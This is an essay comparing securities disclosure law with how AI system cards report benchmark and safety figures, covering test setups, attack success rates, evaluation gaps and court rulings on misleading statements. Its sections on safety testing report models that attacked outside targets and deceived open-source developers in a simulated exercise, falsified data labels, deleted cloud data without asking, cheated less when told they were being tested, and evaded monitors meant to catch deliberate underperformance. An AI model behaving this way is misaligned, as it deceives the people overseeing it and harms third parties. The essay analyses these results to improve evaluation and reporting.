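# What Securities Disclosure Law Suggests for Quantitative Claims in AI System Cards

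## What is a system card, and what does securities disclosure law do?

A system card is a report that a developer (the company that builds and releases an AI model) publishes with a new model, giving its capability and safety test results. Some developers call it a "model card". Securities disclosure law governs what companies must and may not tell investors. In both settings, a seller describes its own product using numbers it chose and measured itself, and most readers cannot repeat the measurements. US securities regulators have worked on that problem since the 1930s, while system cards in their present form date only from the early 2020s.

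### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, cyberattack ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model carries out tasks with software tools, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days later, covers many of the same topics and adds chapters on health advice and on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

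Most of the numbers in system cards fall into four overlapping kinds. One kind is the capability score, which measures how well a model does a task. For instance, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to the sort of questions clinicians ask.

Safety rates measure how often a model misbehaves or how often it resists attempts to make it misbehave. A common one is the attack success rate, the percentage of these attempts that succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, planted malicious instructions in material that GPT-6 Astra would read while working. OpenAI reports that 8.5% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 27.0% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

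Comparisons set a result beside a baseline, such as human performance, an earlier model or an internet search. ARC Prize, whose test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. To set that baseline, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level using only the players who completed that level. Excluding people who got stuck makes the human baseline somewhat stronger than the performance of a random member of the public.

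System cards also report judgments about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. These judgments rest on numbers and bear on which safeguards a developer applies. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

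### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure a model. A tester connects the model to software that presents each task, passes along the model's answers or actions, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Human or automatic graders apply the scoring rule to each result, and the tester averages the scores. The test setup is everything besides the model that affects the score, including prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget, and any tasks left out. These are all choices, and some of them change the score more than a new generation of model does.

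The scoring rule is also a choice. On HealthBench Professional, long answers have more chances to satisfy the graders' criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowers its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. The reason for the adjustment is sensible, and OpenAI prints both figures. But on the older, general HealthBench, the adjustment changes which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted score of the five models in OpenAI's comparison, at 58.3, but its raw score of 56.9 puts it third, behind GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, two earlier OpenAI models.

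ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-game benchmark, shows how much a test setup can affect a score. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. An alternative setup preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the alternative setup, its best score was 99.9%, and the same range of reasoning budgets changed the score by only about three points.

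OpenAI had argued for the more generous conditions a few weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT users get these settings anyway, so a test without them understates the product. ARC Prize defends the standard setup on the grounds that identical, minimal conditions allow a fair comparison across companies. Both arguments are reasonable because the two setups measure different things.

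Trouble starts when figures from different setups end up side by side. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. A reader going down that column would credit the whole rise to the model. With the standard setup on both sides, the rise is from about 8% to about 63%, which is still enormous but is a different claim. (ARC Prize has said it will publish both results from now on, with labels.)

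The number of attempts similarly affects safety rates. OpenAI's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a given scenario succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and 8.5% at 15 attempts would correspond to a *p* of about 0.6%. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so the true single-attempt average is probably higher, but it is below 8.5%. OpenAI's chart shows results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and the text gives the 15-attempt result, which is the least flattering. A developer that reported the single-attempt figure under the same name would look much safer without changing its model.

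Omitted tasks are harder to notice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and noted that Claude's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The size of the lead depends partly on how those tasks would have counted.

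### US securities law in outline

Congress passed the two main statutes after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares and bonds to the public. Before selling, a company must file a registration statement, whose core is the prospectus, which tells investors about the business, its finances and its risks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs trading afterwards. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. It also requires companies with publicly traded shares to file an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K, usually within four business days of certain important events.

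The financial statements in these reports must follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard rules for US company accounts. GAAP determines when a sale counts as revenue and when spending counts as a cost, so profits are roughly comparable across companies. Companies may also publish non-GAAP measures, which they adjust in their own way, such as "adjusted earnings" that leave out the cost of closing a factory. The SEC allows this on certain conditions. The best known is that the company must provide a reconciliation, a table showing step by step how the adjusted figure differs from the standard one. OpenAI's length-adjusted health score, published with the raw score and the penalty formula, is close to a voluntary reconciliation.

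Much of the law depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may or may not happen, courts consider both probability and size, so an unlikely disaster can be material.

Securities law imposes two kinds of obligation that are easy to confuse. A duty to disclose requires a company to speak, and the SEC's forms list the topics a reporting company must address. A ban on misleading statements applies only once a company has spoken. Under the ban alone, a company may generally keep quiet about a subject, but if it discusses the subject, it must not lie or tell a half-truth, which is a literally true statement that misleads because of what it omits. Private companies are subject mainly to the ban. As Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, the SEC's anti-fraud rules bind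 private companies, but the continuing duty to report does not.

Suppose a developer knows that attackers succeed against its model 1% of the time with one attempt and 12% of the time with fifteen. If its system card gave neither figure, the developer would not violate a ban on misleading statements. It might well violate the ban if the card presented the 1% as proof that the model resists determined attackers. Only a duty to disclose would require the developer to publish the 12% if it preferred to say nothing.

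Liability also depends on the speaker's state of mind and on the type of statement. Investors must prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth, when they sue under the main anti-fraud rule of the 1934 Act, but not when they sue a company over a false registration statement under the 1933 Act. The law is more lenient toward forward-looking statements (projections, plans or expectations) than toward statements of present or past fact. Congress gave many forward-looking statements a safe harbor, which protects the speaker from liability if certain conditions are met.

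### How far the comparison holds

System cards most resemble securities disclosures in that the party reporting the figures knows more than its readers. A company's managers see the books and decide whether to lead with revenue, profit or some adjusted figure. An AI developer is in much the same position. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house, and that it generally took figures for competitors' models from those competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards. Outsiders often cannot rerun a test because the developer ran it on a version of the model without the usual safeguards, or on private data. Published figures can also change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, five metrics in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication.

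False statements in securities disclosures and in system cards cause different kinds of harm. An investor might pay $50 for a share because of a false statement, then see it fall to $30 when the truth comes out. That investor has a reason to sue and a loss that a court can estimate. A person hurt by a wrong safety number may never have heard of the system card. If an AI agent with access to an office inbox is easier to hijack than its developer reported, the victims include everyone whose messages were in that inbox. They bought nothing from the developer and relied on no statement, and their loss may be impossible to measure in money.

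System cards also lack anything like GAAP. A reconciliation needs a standard figure to start from, and benchmarks change too often to provide one. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from its previous cards with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. It has also retired two of its older tests of resistance to planted instructions because recent models score close to the maximum. Materiality would need adapting too. Courts can ask what a reasonable investor would care about because investors broadly want the same thing, but a hospital, a bank's security team and a biosecurity official want quite different things from the same system card.

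The rules about presentation (showing the standard figure, showing the steps, and saying what was left out) probably carry over to system cards more easily than the rules about compensation, because presentation rules can work without anyone identifying a victim.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The most developed proposal comes from Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project, a program of the Social Science Research Council led by the economist Ilan Strauss and the technologist Tim O'Reilly. Their model is a 2023 SEC rule on cybersecurity, which requires public companies to report a material incident on Form 8-K within four business days and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. They want the SEC to:

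- issue guidance on which AI activities and incidents are material
- add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K
- add a standing section on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies to Form 10-K
- keep prosecuting companies that mislead investors about AI.

The fifth proposal targets companies that stay private. In 2012 Congress raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000 (or 500 who are not "accredited", meaning wealthy or high-earning). An investment vehicle that pools many people's money can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles and cap how much a company can raise privately before it must report. OpenAI and Anthropic were both outside the reporting system when they wrote in October 2025, but Anthropic has since filed a prospectus.

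The brief's evidence for a gap is a set of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified those with usable text by tone and rated two-thirds of them positive. Most concerned deals and other commercial news, and few mentioned safety. This is decent evidence that companies use the form to announce good news when they aren't required to report bad news, though tone is a crude measure and the filings don't show how many incidents went unreported. The claim that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked" has weaker support, since the brief gives no before-and-after figures.

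In the brief, Strauss and colleagues deliberately say little about the numbers in a system card. They want companies to disclose effects on their operations, customers or finances, and they explicitly reject "abstract AI capability" as the thing to report. Safety rates serve only as internal warning signs. An unusual change in "harmful-output and jailbreak rates" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) would prompt a company to consider whether it had something to report. Under this scheme, a model could become much easier to misuse without the company having to file anything, as long as its operations, customers and finances were unaffected.

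*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) addresses that limitation. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, observes that the risk section takes up about 30% of Anthropic's prospectus and mentions rogue agents, job losses and catastrophe, but treats them as risks to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti argues that its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

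He would fill the new document partly from a register of 103 AI risks he assembled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. On human oversight, for example, the company would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Attribution looks like the hard part, because it is not obvious how much of an industry's harm one company should have to report as its own. His examples of missing harms include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on software, and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content. None of those cases involved an Anthropic model.

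Chakravorti widens the audience from shareholders to the public, which is the right audience for a safety number. But his proposal, like the AI Disclosures Project's, specifies which subjects a company must cover. A developer could comply with both and still choose whether to report 62.7% or 99.9%.

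## Where do the numbers in system cards fall short?

Most published AI test results lack details that a reader would need to repeat the test or compare the score with another. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions as well as developers' own reports, so the findings describe public reporting in general and not only system cards.

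### What public test results leave out

An Evaluation Card is a standard record that combines a test result, a description of the benchmark and basic facts about the model. Reuel and colleagues derived its fields from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run or rely on evaluations. Software then runs four checks on the records. EvalCards is a separate, narrower proposal that covers some of the same material.

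| Check | What the software looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and maximum answer length; for AI agents, also the test plan and limits | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| Completeness | 28 fields describing the benchmark and the test | The median benchmark has 10.7% of them filled |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a single reporter |
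| Comparability | Gaps of more than 5% between organizations' scores for the same model and metric | 51.9% of 181 comparable groups have one |

The reproducibility finding is the most solid, partly because the standard is so lenient. A record can pass without naming the hardware or the random seed, yet almost none pass. Every result for agents lacked the plan and limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues had records from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers 0.0%. A blank field may only mean that a setting wasn't copied from a developer's PDF into the database, so some developers have probably disclosed more than this suggests, but anyone comparing models on a leaderboard sees the same blanks.

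The completeness figure is weaker than it looks. Many of the 28 fields come from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. Since two-thirds of benchmarks have no description, the median more or less has to fall in that group. A benchmark documented in an excellent paper could score 11% because nobody has processed the paper yet.

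The comparability figure of 51.9% also needs care because it rests on a small sample. It counts only groups where reporters' scores could be compared, which makes it more useful than the 7.2% that Reuel and colleagues also give for disagreement between reporters. The lower figure is a share of all pairs with more than one reporter (roughly 900), most of which apparently had no two scores on the same metric. Some of the gaps are large. Published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, run from 84.7% to 98.9%. Other gaps may come from mixing up models. The study lists Llama 3.2 at both 20.9% and 61.8% on a general knowledge test, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and comparing a small version with a large one could explain much of the difference.

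Only 0.8% of the safety benchmark results came solely from developers, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The low safety figure is probably little reassurance about system cards, because many of the safety tests in them are private.

### Biological and chemical tests in three 2025 reports

A narrower study looks more directly at what system cards disclose, using a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories, but they never all apply at once because some are alternatives (one set for human graders, another for automatic ones). The criteria cover only the reporting, so a bad test would score well if it were fully described.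 If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent the grades to the companies for comment.

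No developer came close to full marks. On its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Taking the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports, Reed and colleagues counted 16 of 23 at least partly met, eight of them fully. So a developer could have improved a good deal just by copying its competitors. Their main findings by category were:

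| Category | What STREAM asks for | What the developers provided |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the results that would rule it in or out, a sample question | None gave a sample question |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, scoring method, details of the graders | OpenAI explained its changes to a lab-protocol test well, but not the effect of the format it used for a virology test |
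| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | None gave full details of the techniques |
| Performance | Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | On the virology test, only Google gave labeled confidence intervals |
| Baseline | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it | On the virology test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and Google did not |
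| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, review time, disagreements | None said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion |

The gap in the last row seems the most serious for a safety claim. If a developer never says which results would have led it to call a model dangerous, readers can't tell whether the tests could have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it combined them into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would count as warnings, which they could later revise.

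Google's missing human scores also made a practical difference. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but not how much skill the model has. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.)

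Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and all three graders had helped write the checklist. They also picked companies that were among the most open about these tests, so the industry average at the time was probably worse. They had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed.

### Scores that depended on a choice

The virology test shows how a test's format can hide a change in a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A biosecurity official reading those scores would conclude that o3 added no new risk. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues think scores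 on the easier version may have reached a ceiling.

OpenAI disclosed the format, and it wasn't ignoring an established method, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. The report's weakness was that nothing in it indicated that the format might obscure a difference.

The unit of measurement can matter as much as the format. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model withstood 99.79% of OpenAI's own automated attempts to plant malicious instructions, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. That is a failure rate of about 0.2%, while Gray Swan's figure in the same card, for 15 attempts, is 8.5%. The attackers also differed, so the figures don't contradict each other, but both could be called "attack success rate".

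The choice of test cases can make a new model's progress look larger than it is. OpenAI built its main set of harmful-request tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose an old and a new model each handle 90% of difficult requests well, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester collects 100 requests that the old model got wrong, the old model scores 0 on them and the new one scores about 90, although neither model is better. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion would be smaller but in the same direction.

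OpenAI discloses that these tests are difficult and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. It acknowledges a similar problem with its jailbreak tests, on which it expects older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to beat them. Half of those prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. These prompts test whether Astra only learned to resist familiar attacks, but they don't remove the older models' disadvantage.

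In its launch post, OpenAI reported results from a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and checks whether it breaks into something outside its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same tendency with a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some of these actions involved inventing identities to deceive open-source developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

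OpenAI printed the institute's results in its own system card. Six days after the release, it revised the card's alignment section to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, praises Astra's alignment without mentioning this limit. The summary in the current card is nearly identical but now refers to "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness".

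A test result can depend on which version of the model is tested. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio tested several variants, including one with the external biological filters switched off to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of this kind rarely refused to help with evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

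"Rarely refuses" and "always refuses" were both accurate descriptions of something called GPT-6.2 Astra within about two weeks of each other. This mostly shows outside testing working as intended. The system card also acknowledges a setback of this general kind. In the highlights that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks decline. Still, a perfect score after a fix aimed at a known failure is weaker evidence than a perfect score on the first try, and readers can only tell the two apart if someone publishes the test history.

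A cruder practice is to test several versions and report the best. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies had tried multiple variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. They worry that companies might be tempted to do the same with safety tests, publishing results only for the version with safeguards switched on.

### When the model recognizes the test

These problems all concern what a developer tells its readers. Evaluation awareness would remain a problem even if the developer disclosed everything, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

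A model can learto detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer can then publish, in good faith, an accurate number that gives a false picture of how the model behaves in use. Accounting has no close counterpart to this, because managers who manipulate the books before an audit know they have done so. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, since their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests lasted, but Volkswagen's engineers put that software there on purpose.

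The issue was already visible in 2025. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that the testing organization Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic replied that it still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's existing tests as tests with a probability of 99.72%, and that a new method based on realistic usage lowered the rate sharply.

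Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), a rate more than 99% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

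The 0% result on the hacking test has a similar weakness. OpenAI found that the model often reasoned about the test itself, largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says readers can treat tests where this happens much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. Astra often suspected that the UK institute's exercise was simulated, and if it attacks outside targets only when that suspicion is correct, the 12% overstates the danger in real use.

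OpenAI tried to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. It took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

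This is the right kind of check, and the result is encouraging for Astra, but OpenAI could only exclude awareness that the models wrote down. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. The check will become less informative if later models continue this trend.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could also distort measurements of dangerous abilities, where a low score makes the model look safe. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could evade the monitors meant to detect this. Nobody has shown that it underperforms without being instructed to, but the possibility makes a low score on a weapons test harder to trust.

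OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card on November 17, 2026. The highlights Mowshowitz quotes say that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while the two performed about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but that depends on how much awareness improves a model's behavior under test, which a count of aware responses doesn't measure.

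*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) identifies the same gap in Anthropic's reporting. Anthropic examines Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words, and uses an automatic judge to rate how much evaluation awareness influenced each transcript. The judge connected awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

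Developers can measure, at least roughly, how much a model's test results depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The sentence reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It is also unclear how often Fable 5.2 had already guessed that it was being tested without being told, so the 34% may understate how often it cheats when it doesn't suspect a test. Peralice tried only one added sentence because such measurements are expensive, but a developer with a much larger budget could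 repeat the comparison on its most important safety tests and report both rates.

### What newer cards do better

Recent cards have improved on several points where Reed and colleagues found the 2025 reports lacking. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak tests and states that it ran these and its harmful-request tests without the external safeguards that protect the released product. In the GPT-6.2 card, it reports that one biology test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*), so readers can now see that the test is very small. Anthropic's use of a model's internal activity is also an advance, because it can catch awareness that the model never puts into words.

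OpenAI's Astra card has a dated change log, which shows that the health scores changed on September 22 because of a misconfigured test. The log entry omits the old scores and the nature of the error. Comparisons over time are also difficult because OpenAI's figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A reader who finds different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in two cards may be unable to tell whether the model or the test changed.

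Fuller disclosure could fix some of these faults:

- **Missing settings.** Readers don't know the prompts, tools, limits or number of runs.
- **Altered tests.** A familiar benchmark name covers a different format or set of questions.
- **Unclear units.** A rate could be per attempt or per series of attempts.
- **Unclear versions.** The tested model differs from the released one, or an older model's score comes from a later update.
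- **No reference point.** Readers can't tell whether a score is high for a human expert or for a dangerous system.
- **No stated tripwire.** The developer doesn't say what result would have changed its conclusion.

Others would remain until someone ran more or different tests:

- **A single reporter.** Nobody outside the developer has checked the score.
- **Lopsided test cases.** The developer chose cases on which its older models fail.
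- **Evaluation awareness.** The score is accurate for the test but may not carry over to ordinary use.

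## When does the law treat an accurate number as misleading?

A developer can mislead readers without printing a false number. It can report how often a single attack succeeds but omit the success rate after fifteen attempts, or give a score without mentioning the tasks it dropped. Companies that sell shares can mislead investors in the same ways, and the main US rule against securities fraud covers some of these omissions. Rule 10b-5(b), which the SEC issued under the 1934 Act, bans untrue statements of material fact, and also bans leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. Investors who sue under the rule must show scienter, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money because of it.

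### Half-truths and silence

The US Supreme Court drew the line between a half-truth and silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. The SEC requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their revenue, and Moab, an investor, argued that leaving out such a trend was enough to violate Rule 10b-5(b).

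The Court unanimously disagreed. An investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading, even if the company had a duty to disclose the missing fact. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. Even when no statement is misleading, the SEC can enforce its own disclosure requirements, and the 1933 Act makes companies liable for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement.

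The Court may also have left room to treat silence as misleading when the silence itself conveys something. According to a passage quoted in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, a pure omission requires circumstances that don't give "any particular meaning to that silence". Suppose a developer reports results from the same jailbreak test in five system cards, then drops the test from the sixth after a bad result. Regular readers might take the gap to mean that nothing had changed. It's unclear whether a court would find the gap misleading, since the developer could reply that it made no statement about jailbreaks in the sixth card.

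### Which omitted facts are material

A missing fact matters legally only if it is material. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to see it as important when voting. The lower court had used a looser test, which counted every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might consider important". The justices worried that under such a test, companies afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivia. The same concern applies to system cards, some of which already run past 200 pages.

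*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) extended this test to Rule 10b-5 and to events that might never happen. Basic had denied that it was in merger talks when it was. The Court told judges to consider both the probability of an event and its size, and rejected a rule that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. On this reasoning, a failure that occurs once in a thousand uses could be material if each failure let an attacker empty a customer's bank account.

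Companies have repeatedly asked for a numerical cut-off, and the Supreme Court refused one in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that generated about 70% of its revenue. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the company allegedly had evidence of a biological link between Zicam and loss of the sense of smell, and had done no studies to disprove it. It publicly called reports of the problem "completely unfounded and misleading". Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk, meaning one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The Court answered that doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. But a report of harm is not enough by itself, and its source, content or context has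 to make the link to the product credible.

The SEC's staff took a similar view of accounting errors in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999). Many companies and auditors treated errors below 5% as immaterial. The staff accepted 5% as a starting point but not as the whole analysis, because a small error can turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend or trigger a manager's bonus. The closest equivalent in a system card would be a small error in a score that moves a model from just above a risk threshold to just below it. A two-point error would matter far more there than it would far from the threshold.

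A company may lawfully omit even a fact that is material to investors, provided the omission doesn't make anything the company said misleading. The Court in *Matrixx* said that companies control what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market".

### Praise and precise numbers

Courts also dismiss claims about puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, the economic consultant Polek (2026) gives the example of Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign. Align had called China a "great growth market" and its own performance there "tremendous", and a federal appeals court treated both remarks as ordinary corporate optimism.

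A precise statement is harder to excuse because someone can check it. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling on Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car unit. The judge dismissed claims over phrases such as "fully driverless" but let investors pursue claims over the statement that the cars had achieved "Level 4 autonomy". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing to an ordinary reader, but Level 4 has published technical criteria, and the judge could not tell at that early stage whether the cars met them. "Resists 98% of attacks" is much closer to "Level 4" than to "fully driverless" because it reports a test result.

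Stating a number does not by itself make a company liable. Investors also sued the software company GitLab, which had said it already had "14 AI features available to our customers". They lost, partly because they hadn't shown that anything GitLab said was false. Three former employees had described shortcomings, but none named a feature that underperformed.

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends companies in such suits, expect the extra risk to push companies toward "broader, less precise descriptions". If they're right, readers of system cards would learn less, because a developer worried about lawsuits would be safer writing "our most robust model yet" than publishing an attack success rate.

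### Drug trial results

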